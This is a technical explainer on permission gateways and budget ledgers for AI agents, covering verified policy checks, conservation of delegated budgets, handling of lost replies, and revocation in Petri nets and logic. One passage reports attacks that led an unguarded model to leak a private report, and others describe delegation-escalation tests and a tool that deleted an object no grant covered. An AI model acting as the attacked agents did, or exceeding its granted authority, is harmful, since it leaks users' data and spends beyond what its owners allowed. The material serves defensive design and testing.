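Agenra's gateway runs on a core written in Lean, a programming language that can check proofs about code. For each proposed change, a Python program suggests either a series of the three harmless steps or a simulation, and Lean checks the suggestion. A bug in the Python program can therefore make a good change fail the check, but it can't get a bad one certified. A failed check is inconclusive because a change may preserve every workflow even if the program finds no proof.

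Lean uses the same matching code for this check as for live calls. Shivakumar and colleagues also prove that the result covers any message text, addresses the agent discovers during the task, failed calls, and approvals. The proof assumes that the gateway handles one call at a time, that services give the same answers under both policies, and that the task starts after the change, so it doesn't cover changes made during a task.

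The proof does not cover the Python code, which the company has to trust to translate policies correctly for Lean and to run the exact call that Lean checked. The company also has to trust the Lean compiler, the directory, the reviewers and the descriptions of what each tool does. In one test, the researchers registered a batch tool with only some of its effects, and the gateway let it delete something that no grant covered.

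### Testing the checks

The main test used 51 changes to a set of grants. These included all 24 orderings of four grants, adding and removing grants, and changing quotas and restrictions on objects and arguments. A separate program explored every permitted sequence and found that 21 changes preserved all workflows and 30 did not. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the 30. Sixteen certificates came from the three harmless steps, and the other five needed a simulation. Two of the changes that needed a simulation widened what a grant covers and also permitted something forbidden.

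Shivakumar and colleagues wrote these changes themselves, so the perfect score doesn't show how often the method would succeed on companies' real changes. They did test one such change, in which the developers of Dyad, an open-source app builder, raised a free quota from five messages to ten. Agenra certified the change. But Dyad gives back a use when a message fails and resets the quota after a time. Agenra's model does neither, so the certificate covers only successful messages within one period.

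The checks are quick, with median times of about 0.07 to 0.14 seconds. But the number of cases grows rapidly with the number of values the agent must discover, such as addresses, and a test with five such values exceeded the program's limit.

The report task shows why a certificate is not enough to approve a change. Allowing a second directory look-up preserves every workflow and lets the agent recheck Alice's address. Allowing a second send on both lists also preserves every workflow, and Agenra certifies it. But the agent can then send the report twice if a reviewer approves each message, although the task was to send it once. Agenra's separate search for forbidden outcomes found this repeated message when two sends were allowed. With one send allowed, it found no violation in any modelled sequence of up to eight events. The search took about 154 seconds for eight events but less than one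 second for six, so it works only for short tasks.

The tests with live agents give less support for Agenra in particular. They used earlier policies, without the rule that message text must come from Sanitize. Attacks led an unguarded Qwen model to send the private report in 15 of 20 runs, and an unguarded Hermes model in one of 20. Agenra reduced both figures to zero, but so did a guard the researchers wrote by hand for the task. When the researchers replayed the recorded calls, Agenra's policy accepted five messages with text from the wrong source, which the handwritten guard refused. After they added the missing rule, Agenra's policy refused those messages too.

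### Reviewing a change of grants

Suppose the purchasing agent sometimes needs more than its three prepaid look-ups. The company proposes to let the budget pay for look-ups as well, at $2 each. The ledger counts cents, uses first-fit and lists the budget before the prepaid look-ups. A reviewer can check the proposal in six steps:

1. **Write down what must work and what must never happen.** The agent must be able to make three look-ups, place a $300 order and pass $200 to the helper. It must never place a second order or pass on more than $200.
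2. **Find every grant that covers each call, before and after the change.** A look-up now has two, the budget and the prepaid grant.
3. **See whether the change is one of the three harmless kinds.** This one isn't, because it widens an existing grant.
4. **If not, follow the old and new ledgers side by side.** The first look-up leaves $500 in the old budget but $498 in the new one. After the order, the new budget has only $198, so the agent can't pass on $200, even though it still has three prepaid look-ups. Listing the prepaid grant first solves this.
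5. **Add up the uses that the new grants allow for each effect.** Even in the better order, the limit on look-ups rises from three to 253, because $500 pays for another 250. If the company wants only five more, it should add a separate grant for five at the end of the list. With two lists, the smaller total is the limit.
6. **Apply the change only to new tasks, and keep the sequences from step 4 as tests.** A task already under way may have used grants in a way that the review did not consider.

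Some signs of a bad change are visible before any of this work:

- A widened grant stands ahead of a narrower one that covers the same call.
- Two grants overlap, but each also covers something the other doesn't, so no order will suit every task.
- The total for an effect goes up, although the stated reason for the change concerns something else.
- One edit changes both the user's list and the application's list. The second list then no longer limits a mistake in the first. In the report policy, the application's list is simply a copy of the user's.
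- The only evidence is a single successful run.
- Someone has raised a quota so that the agent can retry a failed call. If the first payment went through and only the reply was lost, the extra use pays the supplier twice.

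## Splitting a budget and charging calls that fail or finish late

So far the purchasing agent has had one helper, and every tool call has either worked or failed. With two helpers, the company must make sure their shares don't add up to more than the agent had available. When a supplier doesn't answer, the gateway has to decide what to do with the money before anyone knows whether the order went through.

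### Two helpers and the same $200

Suppose the company allows $200 in total for side costs, and the agent gives a delivery helper and an installation helper a credential each to spend up to $200. A check that compares each limit separately with the amount the agent may pass on approves both credentials, because neither limit exceeds that amount. The helpers can then spend $400 between them. With the $300 order, the company could pay $700 from a budget of $500.

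The check tested for attenuation, but the company needed conservation. Write b for the amount that the parent may delegate, and b₁ to bₙ for the children's limits:

```
attenuation:   b₁ ≤ b,  b₂ ≤ b,  …,  bₙ ≤ b
conservation:  b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ b
```

Any split that satisfies conservation also satisfies attenuation, because limits can't be negative. The two $200 credentials show that the reverse isn't true. Attenuation is enough for reusable authority such as catalogue search, because one helper's use doesn't reduce what is available to the other.

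A gateway can enforce conservation by transferring part of the budget to each helper. When the first helper receives $120 of the $200, the amount left to delegate falls to $80, as it did when the transfer transition fired in the Petri net. Alternatively, the gateway can keep the $200 in one shared balance and charge every helper's payment to it. Both helpers can then have a $200 ceiling, because the gateway refuses any payment that would take their combined spending above $200. Khan's version for the Rig framework used this approach. The drawback of a shared balance is that every payment requires access to it.

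### Ceilings and running balances in three designs

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes identity tokens that agents pass along when they delegate work. For delegation over several steps, the token is a chain of signed blocks. The first block names whoever started the task and sets the permitted actions, a budget ceiling, a maximum number of delegations and an expiry time. Each agent that passes the token on adds a block, and verification fails if that block would widen any power. A service can verify a chain from its signatures in under a millisecond.

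The signatures show what the chain permits, but they don't record what other helpers have spent under chains that start from the same first block. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* describes AIP's dollar figure as a ceiling for each token and notes that the software running the agents remains responsible for total spending. An agent can optionally add a final block that reports the cost of its work, but only after the money has been spent.

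*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) keeps more state by giving each credential a running balance, counted in calls rather than dollars. Its example policy permits one call to a payment tool within 30 seconds, and the gateway checks how many calls remain before it forwards anything. A delegated credential must keep the same action and resource as its parent. Its call budget can't be larger than the parent's, its expiry can't be later, and it must allow fewer further delegations.

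These conditions compare one child with one parent. A supervisor allowed one payment could give each of two workers a credential for one payment, and both credentials would meet the conditions. The design has no stated limit on the workers' combined payments. The gateway could enforce one by charging each worker's call to both the worker's balance and the supervisor's. The nine attacks in the reported delegation tests try to escalate delegated authority or reuse it in unrelated sessions, so the results don't establish whether workers can together exceed the supervisor's limit.

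*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) comes closer by passing consumption down the chain. Each session has six ceilings, including limits on irreversible effects, on compute cost and on "blast radius", a score for how much damage an agent could do. The ceilings cannot rise from one agent to the next, and each agent starts with its parent's consumption already counted against it. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach within its limits never grows along a chain. For budgets, this holds because the child's ceiling is no higher than its parent's and its recorded consumption is no lower, so the child has no more left to spend.

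For money, this rule improves on comparing ceilings alone, because an agent that has spent $50 of a $200 ceiling can pass on only $150. But the theorem covers only a single chain. If the agent delegates to two helpers, each starts with $50 consumed and $150 left, so together they can spend $300 even though each chain satisfies the theorem. One counter for the whole session would prevent this, but the proof doesn't require one. Muruaga's 99 delegation scenarios test chains of two to eight steps.

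### The conservation law in Agent Contracts

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) requires that the parts of a split budget add up to no more than the whole. The paper starts from an incident in late 2025, when two of a research system's four agents got stuck in a loop of clarification requests. The loop went unnoticed for eleven days and cost $47,000. In the paper's framework, each agent works under a contract that sets its inputs, outputs, skills, resource limits, duration, and conditions for success and for stopping. The contract records the budget and the amount used for each resource, so the monitor can calculate what is left.

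When an agent hires others, their limits together must fit within its own:

```
R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ ≤ R_parent
```

R lists several resources, such as dollars, model tokens and web searches, and the inequality must hold for each one. A child can hire further agents under the same rule and return what it doesn't use. The two $200 credentials would fail immediately because they total $400.

Ye and Tan report no violations of this law in their delegation experiment, which ran three agents on 50 topics. This is a useful check of the program, but any program that adds up the shares at every delegation should pass it. They did not test what happens to the shares when messages disappear or processes crash. In another experiment, contracts reduced model-token use in iterative workflows by 90%, with a variance 525 times lower. This suggests that limits can stop runaway loops, but it is little evidence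 about dividing a budget between agents.

Like two of the setups that Khan tested, the monitor checks limits between actions, so a single call can exceed its budget.

A smaller problem is that the definitions conflict when consumption equals the budget. A contract satisfies its limits while consumption is less than *or equal to* the budget, but it counts as violated once consumption is greater than *or equal to* the budget. An agent that uses its only approval has therefore both stayed within the limit and violated the contract, unless it has already met the success conditions. The test for violation should use "greater than".

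### How one approval can produce two orders

Even a perfectly divided budget can fail when a reply is lost. Suppose the gateway refunds any order that gets no answer within a minute.

| Event | Budget in the ledger | Approvals in the ledger | Orders at the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway deducts $300 and the approval, and sends the order | $200 | 0 | None yet |
| The reply is lost, and the gateway refunds the order | $500 | 1 | Unknown |
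| The agent orders again, and the supplier confirms | $200 | 0 | One confirmed |
| The first order completes late | $200 | 0 | Two, for $600 |

The supplier has charged $600, and one approval has produced two orders. The ledger still looks correct at every stage, and the place invariants of the Petri net hold. At the end it shows one order for one approval, with $300 spent and $200 left, which add up to $500. The mistake was the refund, which treated a missing reply as proof of failure.

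Delegation can hide the same mistake. In the example from *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation*, a coordinator is allowed to make two payments and assigns one to each of two workers. The second worker makes its payment. The first sends its own, but the reply is lost, so the coordinator's software declares that worker dead and refunds its share. The second worker uses the refunded share to make another payment, and then the first worker's payment completes. The workers have now made three payments under a permission for two, although their shares never added up to more than two.

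A longer timeout doesn't solve this. When it runs out, the gateway still has no record showing whether the supplier never received the order or carried it out and answered slowly, and a refund is right only in the first case.

Engineers often use idempotency keys, identifiers that let a service recognize a repeated request and return the earlier result. If the gateway retries the first order under its original key, a supplier that supports such keys will not ship two lamps. But in the table, the agent places a new order with its own key after the refund, so the supplier has no reason to treat it as a repeat. A company's own systems can have the same problem, for example when the gateway recognizes duplicates by one identifier and the ledger gives every retry a different one.

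Another remedy is to cancel the duplicate order. The cancellation may fail or incur a fee, and even if it succeeds, the company will have exceeded its budget in the meantime. Cancelling is also an action with outside effects, so it needs its own authority and ledger entry.

Agenra's rule of never refunding a failed call prevents the second order, but it also means that a supplier's outage can use up the approval and $300 even when no order exists.

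### Holding the money until the outcome is known

The alternative is to keep the money charged while the outcome is uncertain and return it only on proof. ToolFence does this for counted uses with its "held" counter, and card payments use holds in a similar way. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* extends the idea to several resources and ledgers. Each agent or helper may have its own ledger, while the gateway sits in front of the supplier's payment interface.

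1. The agent's ledger reserves $300 and the approval. In the same database transaction, it stores the exact order, the maximum price and a permanent identifier for this operation. The order can't leave yet.
2. The ledger moves the reserved amounts into quarantine, signs a permit for this order and releases the message for sending.
3. The gateway checks the permit and accepts the order once. If the same order arrives again, the gateway returns the stored result. If a different order arrives under the same identifier, the gateway refuses it.
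4. While the outcome is unknown, the money and the approval stay in quarantine. A timeout may prompt the gateway to look for an answer, but it moves nothing.
5. A signed receipt settles the order. The actual price becomes spent, and any difference from the maximum returns to the budget. Proof that the order did not happen and cannot happen later returns everything. If neither arrives, an administrator can retire the amount, which makes it permanently unspendable.

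The sequence of events in step 2 matters because a computer can crash between any two of them. If the ledger crashes after the move into quarantine but before the message leaves, $300 stays tied up until the gateway can show that nothing arrived. If the message left first, a crash could produce an order with no money set aside for it. Moving the money first risks leaving it idle but avoids an uncovered order. A crash between steps 1 and 2 is easier to repair because the ledger's own records show that the message never left.

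Here is the lost reply again under these rules:

| Moment | Available | Reserved | Quarantined | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500, approval | – | – | – |
| The ledger reserves the order | $200 | $300, approval | – | – |
| The order leaves, and the reply is lost | $200 | – | $300, approval | – |
| The agent tries a second order | $200 | – | $300, approval | – |
| The receipt for the first order arrives | $200 | – | – | $300, approval |

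The second attempt fails because the agent has no available approval and is $100 short. While it waits, the agent can still pass the remaining $200 to its helper.

A supplier's message that it has no such order doesn't prove that nothing happened, because the order may still be travelling through the network. The gateway must first install a fence, which is a lasting refusal to accept this order or any other request from the same outdated period of authority. An order that the gateway accepted before the fence may still complete, so the ledger can return the $300 only with both the fence and proof that the gateway never accepted the order.

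Retiring part of a budget gives up the use of that money for safety. Once the administrator retires the $300, it stays retired even if a receipt turns up later. The ledger records the receipt without moving any money. If the company needs a lamp urgently, the manager can issue another approval and the finance office can add $100. They would be accepting the risk that two lamps arrive, and the ledger would show who accepted it.

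Not every grant needs this treatment. The specification can add two columns to the inventory of the agent's grants:

| Grant | If the call provably failed | If the outcome is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Return the amount | Hold the maximum price |
| Order approval | Return it with the money | Hold it with the money |
| Price look-ups | Count the look-up as used | Count the look-up as used |
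| Catalogue search | Nothing to return | Nothing to hold |

The inventory already counts unanswered look-ups as used. Losing the only approval and $300 justifies receipts and fences, but losing one of three look-ups hardly does, because it does the company little harm.

### An equation for the ledger and one for the world

The faulty refund left a ledger that added up, so the protocol needs a second condition that connects the ledger to actual orders. The first condition is ledger conservation:

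```
available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + retired = issued
```

The paper calls the last two amounts on the left "committed" and "forfeited". Money is in transit when one ledger has released it and another has not yet accepted it.

We can prove the equation by treating each unit of the budget as a separate item with one location. Every item starts in "available". Each step of the protocol takes certain items from one location and puts each in exactly one other, within a single transaction. A repeated message returns the earlier decision and moves nothing. By induction, every item always has exactly one location, so the six amounts always add up to the amount issued. In Petri net terms, this is a place invariant over six places.

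Effect conservation has two parts. Every order or payment that occurs must have exactly one operation in the ledger that covers it. And the company's exposure must stay within the budget:

```
actual charges of settled operations
  + maximum charges of quarantined and retired operations  ≤  issued
```

In the faulty run, ledger conservation holds throughout. Effect conservation fails when the first order completes, because the refund has released the money that covered it. The actual charges then total $600 against $500 issued. Under the repaired protocol, money for settled orders is in "spent" and money for uncertain ones is in "quarantined" or "retired". These amounts don't overlap, so their total can't exceed the budget.

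The bound needs four conditions at once. Leaving out any one of them allows an overrun even with a single $100 unit:

| Missing condition | What can happen to one $100 unit |
|---|---|
| Each unit has one owner | Two helpers reserve the same $100 under different identifiers, and both payments succeed |
| Each operation has at most one effect | The service carries out one payment request twice |
| The receipt reports the whole charge | The service charges $100 and reports $0, so the ledger makes the $100 available again |
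| The fence comes before reuse | The $100 returns to the budget, and the gateway then accepts the old request |

Different people often build the parts, so a reviewer can use this table as a list of questions. For example, the database team may guarantee the first condition and the supplier the second, but nobody may have checked that the receipt includes delivery charges.

### When two ledgers lose contact

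A shared balance is the simplest way to serve two helpers, but it fails when the network splits. Suppose the agent and a helper run in different data centres, each with a copy of a $100 balance. The connection breaks, and both receive a request to spend $100. Each copy shows enough money, so both approve. When the connection returns, the copies merge into a balance of zero, which looks valid even though $200 has been spent.

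*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* proves that no cleverer protocol can avoid this choice. Suppose a protocol promises that either side, while isolated, will approve a request for the last $100 using only its own records. Consider three situations:

1. Only the agent receives a request. By the promise, it approves.
2. Only the helper receives a request. By the promise, it approves.
3. Both receive requests. The agent has exactly the same information as in the first situation, so it approves. The helper has the same information as in the second, so it approves too.

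In the third situation, two payments use the same $100. Perfectly reliable computers would not prevent this, because the argument involves no crashes. Randomizing the decisions would not either, because any coin tosses that lead to approval in the first two situations can also occur together in the third.

The solution is to decide before the split who owns the $100. The paper calls this exclusive escrow and credits the idea to earlier database research. If the agent has already moved $200 to the helper's ledger and kept $300, then during a split the agent can still place its order and the helper can still pay for delivery, but neither can spend the other's share. If the helper needs only $50, the other $150 stays unused until the two reconnect.

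A company therefore has to choose which drawback to accept. A central balance uses money efficiently, but a helper that can't reach it must stop. Separate shares let every helper work up to its own limit but can leave each with too little to pay for a single call, as in Khan's split-budget test. Exclusive escrow lets shares move while the ledgers can communicate, which reduces the amount of unusable money but doesn't eliminate it.

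Moving a share of the budget between ledgers also creates a period of uncertainty. The agent's ledger deducts $200 and marks it as in transit, and neither side can spend it. Each transfer has one record, which can change only once, from "pending" to either "accepted" or "cancelled". If the helper's ledger doesn't respond, the agent can't take the money back just because a timeout has passed, since the helper may already have accepted it, so cancelling requires proof that the helper can no longer accept.

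Combining leftover shares can count the same money twice. Agents often work in several branches that report to one reviewer. If two helpers each report $80 remaining, and both reports refer to the same $80, adding them produces $160. The protocol therefore combines shares only if they have no unit in common and come from the same original grant. It closes the old shares in the same transaction that creates the new one. A helper can't return money from a payment that is still in quarantine.

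### What the supplier's interface must support

The protocol can settle an order only if someone can establish what happened to it. Suppliers differ in what their interfaces offer, and the paper distinguishes three levels:

| What the service provides | What the company can rely on |
|---|---|
| It recognizes repeated requests, rejects outdated ones and answers questions about outcomes | Every order that passes through the gateway has money set aside for it |
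| It issues receipts but doesn't recognize repeats | The ledger never refunds an uncertain order, but the money may stay tied up for good |
| Nothing beyond the agent's own report | The ledger adds up, but it may not match the supplier's charges |

These levels belong in the specification because the same $500 limit means different things at different suppliers. If a company moves the agent to a supplier on the lowest level, the agent's grants stay the same, but the limit no longer guarantees anything about how much money leaves the company's account.

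Reserving $300 for an order doesn't cap its cost if the shop can later add $25 for delivery. The gateway has to reserve $325, make the shop reject any charge above $300, or treat the limit as an estimate. Taxes and late charges cause the same problem when the receipt leaves them out, because the proof then covers only the amount on the receipt, which may be less than the invoice.

### Model checks and crash tests

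The evidence for the protocol consists of handwritten proofs, checks of small models and tests on a prototype. The models are written in TLA+, a language for describing systems, and a program called TLC checks every state they can reach.

| Model | Size | Distinct states | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement and recovery | Two units, two actors | 16,592 | None |
| Splitting and combining shares | Four units of two kinds | 21 | None |

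A separate JavaScript version of the settlement model also reached 16,592 states without a violation. The matching count is only weak confirmation, because both versions encode the same specification and would share its mistakes. Both also give each unit a single location by design, so checking that the amounts add up doesn't independently test whether each unit has only one owner. The claim of unique ownership depends mainly on the handwritten proof. The smaller model can represent duplicates, but it has only 21 states.

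The checks were more informative when the researchers deliberately broke a rule. When they allowed refunds after a timeout, the JavaScript version reached an unsafe refund in three steps and an uncovered late charge in five. In the other test, they let the system combine old certificates without checking for overlap, and four units became eight. This change removed two safeguards at once, so it doesn't show which matters more.

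For the crash tests, the researchers built a prototype with two processes that store records in separate SQLite databases. They ran ten cases with the correct rules and killed a process nine times, at points such as just before and just after the ledger saved a reservation. In one case, the reply was lost after the effect took place, and in another, an order finished after a fence went up. A separate program checked the saved records and found no violations in the ten cases. It detected the overrun in an eleventh case, where a refund followed a timeout.

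These results support the design for one ledger and one gateway. The prototype cannot move money between ledgers or combine shares, so the evidence for those steps comes only from the small models and the proofs. The prototype also used a simulated gateway and scripted requests instead of a real supplier and a language model. A company that adopted the protocol would have to show that each part of its software follows the abstract rules and, in particular, that no agent holds a credential that bypasses the gateway.

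### CapLease and simpler alternatives

A company may not need all of this. CapLease, an earlier protocol for agent permissions, keeps durable records of consumable authority through retries, simultaneous use, delegation and crashes, and relies on a receiver that recognizes repeated requests. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* calls it the closest earlier work on durable authorization. The paper's own protocol adds shares that keep working when the network splits, rules for combining them, and a single proof that covers both the ledger and the effects.

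If the purchasing agent and its helper share one ledger, the company mainly needs a durable reservation, a stable identifier for each order and a supplier that recognizes repeats. These requirements match what CapLease covers. If the helper has its own ledger in another data centre, the company also needs a safe way to move the $200. The comparison comes from a paper that proposes a competing design, so a buyer should test both designs against the same lost replies and crashes.

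Standards offer less help. Transaction Tokens for Agents is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal not endorsed by the IETF, the body that develops internet standards. It describes how to carry information about the user and the acting agent through a series of services. It doesn't specify a running balance or which of two helpers may spend the last $100, so a company using these tokens still has to build its own ledger.

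## Withdrawing authority and letting it expire

When a holder uses a grant, what they spend is removed from it. Revocation is harder because another party does it, and it has to reach every copy of the grant and everything derived from it, including money that a helper already holds. It may also arrive while a call is running. Expiry is simpler because the issuer writes the date into the grant at the start, so no later message is needed.

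Revocation is awkward to express in both Petri nets and linear logic, because adding a mark to an ordinary net never disables a transition and adding a formula to Γ never invalidates a proof. A record that the manager has revoked the agent's authority therefore blocks nothing by itself. To block an action, the revocation must take something away, or the net needs a new kind of arc.

### Removing a live mark

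A transition can cancel the single approval by taking its mark. To be able to stop everything the agent does, the company can add a place called "live" with one mark that every call must take and return. Removing that mark blocks all further calls.

| Transition | Marks it takes | Marks it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 1 live, 1 approval, 3 budget | 1 live, 1 orders, 3 spent |
| Look up | 1 live, 1 look-ups | 1 live, 1 prices |
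| Search | 1 live, 1 search | 1 live, 1 search |
| Transfer | 1 live, 1 budget, 1 transfer permits | 1 live, 1 helper |
| Revoke | 1 live | 1 revoked |

After the revoke transition fires, "live" is empty. No transition adds a live mark without first taking one, so the place stays empty and the agent can do nothing more. In linear logic, the rules look like this:

```
Γ:  live ⊗ approval ⊗ unit³ ⊸ live ⊗ order
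    live ⊗ lookup ⊸ live ⊗ !price
    live ⊸ live ⊗ results
    (manager says revoke) ⊗ live ⊸ revoked

Δ:  live, approval, unit⁵, lookup³
```

The catalogue credential can no longer be the formula "search" in Γ, because it must be revocable and nothing can remove a formula from Γ during a proof. The new rule yields the results of one search. If it yielded permission to search, the agent could collect a hundred permissions before the revocation and use them afterwards.

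Neither notation forces the revocation to happen. An enabled transition doesn't have to fire, and if Δ contains both "live" and the manager's statement, the order can still come before the revocation in a proof. The gateway therefore has to apply a revocation as soon as it arrives, before checking another call.

Place invariants can't show that no order follows a revocation. The sum live + revoked is always one, but a marking with one order and one revocation is the same whichever came first. The proof has to use the table of marks that each transition takes, as the argument above did.

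### Reset and inhibitor arcs

Two other encodings use special arcs, which *On Petri Nets with Hierarchical Special Arcs* (Akshay, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2017) defines. A reset arc from a place to a transition removes all marks from the place when the transition fires. A revoke transition with a reset arc from "budget" removes the whole budget, whether $500 or $200 is left. It can fire even if the budget is already empty, because a reset arc doesn't require the place to hold any marks (Comlan, Chatain and colleagues, *Pomsets and Unfolding of Reset Petri Nets*).

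An inhibitor arc lets a transition fire only while a particular place is empty. If an inhibitor arc connects the place "revoked" to the order transition, a single revocation record in that place blocks every order.

| | Live mark | Reset arc | Inhibitor arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspent money | Stays, but the agent can't use it | Disappears from the net | Stays, but the agent can't use it |
| A refund that arrives later | The agent can't use it | The agent can spend it | The agent can't use it |
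| To restore the authority | Put the mark back | Issue a new budget | Remove every revocation record |

The main weakness of the reset arc is that it empties the budget only once, so a later refund can put money back. Resetting also breaks the invariant budget + helper + spent = 5, so the net no longer shows where the money went. A transfer arc, which moves all the marks from one place to another, fixes the accounting if the marks go to a place called "returned".

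A writer can often avoid the special arcs. If there can be only one revocation record, "revoked" is empty exactly when "live" holds its mark, so testing for the live mark does the same job as the inhibitor arc. If the manager, the finance office and the security team may each revoke, three live marks are enough. The inhibitor arc is useful when the number of records has no fixed maximum. Similarly, if one formula or coloured mark carries the whole balance, an ordinary rule can empty it:

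```
(finance says revoke) ⊗ budget(N) ⊸ returned(N)
```

### What a program can still check

A question about nets is decidable if some program answers it correctly for every net. Akshay and colleagues collect the results for four questions:

| Question | Ordinary net | With reset arcs | With inhibitor arcs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the net reach at least these marks? (coverability) | Decidable | Decidable | Undecidable |
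| Can the net reach exactly this marking? (reachability) | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Can the net run forever? (termination) | Decidable | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Can the net get stuck? (deadlock) | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The live mark uses only ordinary arcs, so it doesn't affect which questions are decidable. Whether there can ever be two orders is a coverability question, which remains decidable with reset arcs. Whether the task can end with every dollar either spent or returned is a question about exact amounts, and no program can answer such questions for every reset net.

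The older papers agree that reset arcs can make questions about a net undecidable. *Reset nets between decidability and undecidability* (Dufourd, Finkel and Schnoebelen, 1998) states that reachability is undecidable and proves the same for boundedness, which asks whether the number of marks has an upper limit. *Boundedness of reset P/T nets* (Dufourd, Jancar and Schnoebelen, 1999) shows that boundedness is still decidable with two resettable places but becomes undecidable with three reset arcs. Even decidable questions can be very hard. *Acyclic Petri and Workflow Nets with Resets* (Sinclair-Banks, 2023) lists coverability with resets as Ackermann-complete, meaning its worst-case running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

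Inhibitor arcs leave fewer properties decidable, because two of them are enough to simulate a two-counter machine, a minimal computer that can run any program. Reachability stays decidable if the tests are nested, meaning that the places have a fixed order and a transition that tests one place for emptiness must also test every place below it. Guttenberg, Czerwiński and Lasota (2025) show in *Reachability and Related Problems in Vector Addition Systems with Nested Zero Tests* that reachability is then Ackermann-complete, as it is for ordinary nets.

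The simplest revocation policies satisfy this condition. With one "revoked" place for the agent, each call tests only that place. If the helper has its own "revoked" place and its calls test both, the tests are still nested, with the agent's place at the bottom. With a second helper, the tests are no longer nested, because each helper's calls test the agent's place and its own but not the other helper's. Mixing encodings is also risky. Akshay and colleagues prove that two reset arcs and one inhibitor arc can make even coverability undecidable.

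These limits matter only if some place can collect unlimited marks, for example because the finance office may top up the budget any number of times. The purchasing agent's net had 24 markings, and the live mark raises this to 48, so a program can list them all. Designers of general workflow software can't assume that the number of markings is finite. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (2025) completes a proof that every standard version of soundness (the usual test that a workflow can finish properly) is undecidable for workflows that use resets to cancel actions.

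### Grants with dates

To handle expiry, DeYoung, Garg and Pfenning, in *An Authorization Logic with Explicit Time*, attach a time interval I to every assumption:

```
A[[I]]    A holds throughout I, for any number of uses
A[I]      A is good for exactly one use, at some moment in I
A @ I     A with its interval, as a formula that can be part of a larger one
```

An assumption that holds for an interval also holds for any shorter interval inside it. To get access at time t, the requester must prove that the permission holds for the interval [t, t], which contains only that moment.

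Suppose the manager's approval is valid from Monday 5 to Friday 9 October and the money is valid all month. Taking a day as the smallest unit of time, the agent wants to order on Wednesday:

```
Γ:     (approval ⊗ unit³ ⊸ order) [[(−∞, ∞)]]
Δ:     approval [5 Oct, 9 Oct]
       unit [1 Oct, 31 Oct]   (three copies)
Goal:  order [7 Oct, 7 Oct]
```

1. The interval from 5 to 9 October contains the 7th, so the approval holds that day. So do the three units.
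2. The rule for ⊗ requires all its parts to hold for the same interval. Here they all hold on the 7th, which gives approval ⊗ unit³ for that day.
3. The order rule is valid at all times, so it turns them into an order on the 7th.

On Monday 12 October, step 1 fails for the approval, though the money is still valid. On Thursday the 8th, the dates are fine, but the agent has no approval left because Wednesday's proof used it up. The limit on dates and the limit on uses apply independently.

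The logic doesn't combine adjacent intervals. A catalogue credential for October and another for November each prove access on any single day they cover, but together they don't prove access for the whole two months. Putting a second date around a dated formula has no effect, because (A @ I) @ I′ is equivalent to A @ I. Wrapping a month-long approval in "this week" to shorten it therefore leaves it valid for the month.

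To change a date, a rule has to consume the old grant and produce a new one. DeYoung and colleagues do this for a professor who moves a homework deadline. The equivalent rule for an approval is:

```
(manager says end(t)) ⊗ approval @ [s, e] ⊗ (s ≤ t ≤ e)  ⊸  approval @ [s, t]
```

Setting t to the present revokes the approval. The approval must be linear, since otherwise the original would remain valid alongside the shortened one. The rule works by consuming an approval, so it can't affect one that the agent has already used.

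Most gateways don't need the full logic. DeYoung and colleagues prove that if dates appear only on whole credentials, a checker can verify the proof without the dates and then confirm that every credential is valid for the time of the request. The full logic is needed for rules that calculate new dates, such as their example of a rule that gives employees a parking permit for the next month if they request a space before the end of the current one.

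### A file system that checks at every access

The proof-carrying file system mentioned earlier, which issues a pass after verifying a proof, also supports revocation. *A Proof-Carrying File System with Revocable and Use-Once Certificates* (Morgenstern, Garg and Pfenning, 2011) handles revocation outside the logic. To withdraw a certificate, the issuer adds the certificate's name to a table of revoked certificates, and the file system refuses any proof that depends on it. This works like an inhibitor arc, except that the system queries a database instead of testing for an empty place.

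Each pass lists the reusable and single-use certificates that its proof relied on. When somebody presents a pass, the file system first checks its other conditions, such as the time, and then takes these steps:

1. Open an exclusive database transaction, so that no other request can change the records.
2. Check that none of the reusable certificates is in the revocation table.
3. Check that all the single-use certificates exist and are unused.
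4. Mark the single-use certificates as used and commit the transaction.
5. Grant access.

The revocation check and the deduction are in the same transaction, so a revocation can't take effect between them. A crash between steps 4 and 5 can use up a certificate without giving access, but an administrator can use the logs to restore the certificate.

According to the paper's introduction, issuers can revoke both kinds of certificate, but step 2 of the published procedure checks only the reusable ones for revocation. The verifier checks both kinds before it issues the pass. If the program follows the steps as written, an issuer who revokes a single-use certificate after the pass is issued is too late. A gateway should check whether either kind has been revoked at the time of the call.

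Morgenstern and colleagues measured how long it took to read a file's details, such as its length and owner, when the permission depended on different certificates:

| Certificates | Time per file |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 ms |
| 1 reusable | about 3.1 ms |
| 100 reusable | 4.8–5.6 ms |
| 1 single-use | 156 ms |
| 100 single-use | 279 ms |

Checking for revocation is fast because it only reads the database, and increasing the table from 1,000 to 10,000 revoked certificates barely changed the time. Recording a use is slow because it writes to the database. In two tests that unpacked and compiled software, checking one reusable certificate per permission added about 1% and 4% to the total time. The machine had a 7,200 rpm hard disk, so the 156-millisecond figure is a poor guide to current hardware, but writing should still be slower than reading.

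### Revoking during a call

In a net, an order is a single step, so a revocation comes either before or after it. A real order has a start and an end. With the ledger stages from the previous section, the effect of a revocation depends on how far the order has got:

| Stage of the order | What the revocation can do |
|---|---|
| The gateway hasn't reserved the money | Block the order |
| The money is reserved, but the order hasn't left | Cancel the reservation and the approval |
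| The order has left, and its outcome is unknown | Block later calls, while the money stays on hold |
| The supplier has confirmed | Nothing to this order |

Suppose the manager revokes the approval while an order is on its way, and the supplier then proves that the order never happened. Without the revocation, the ledger would return both the $300 and the approval to the agent. With it, the ledger should return the money to the finance office and cancel the approval. If the revocation were only a reset, the agent could use the returned approval and money again.

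The opposite mistake is to make settlement depend on the live mark. A net with separate transitions for starting and settling an order should check that mark only at the start. If settling also requires it, revoking authority after the order starts leaves the $300 on hold forever, even after the supplier has charged for the lamp.

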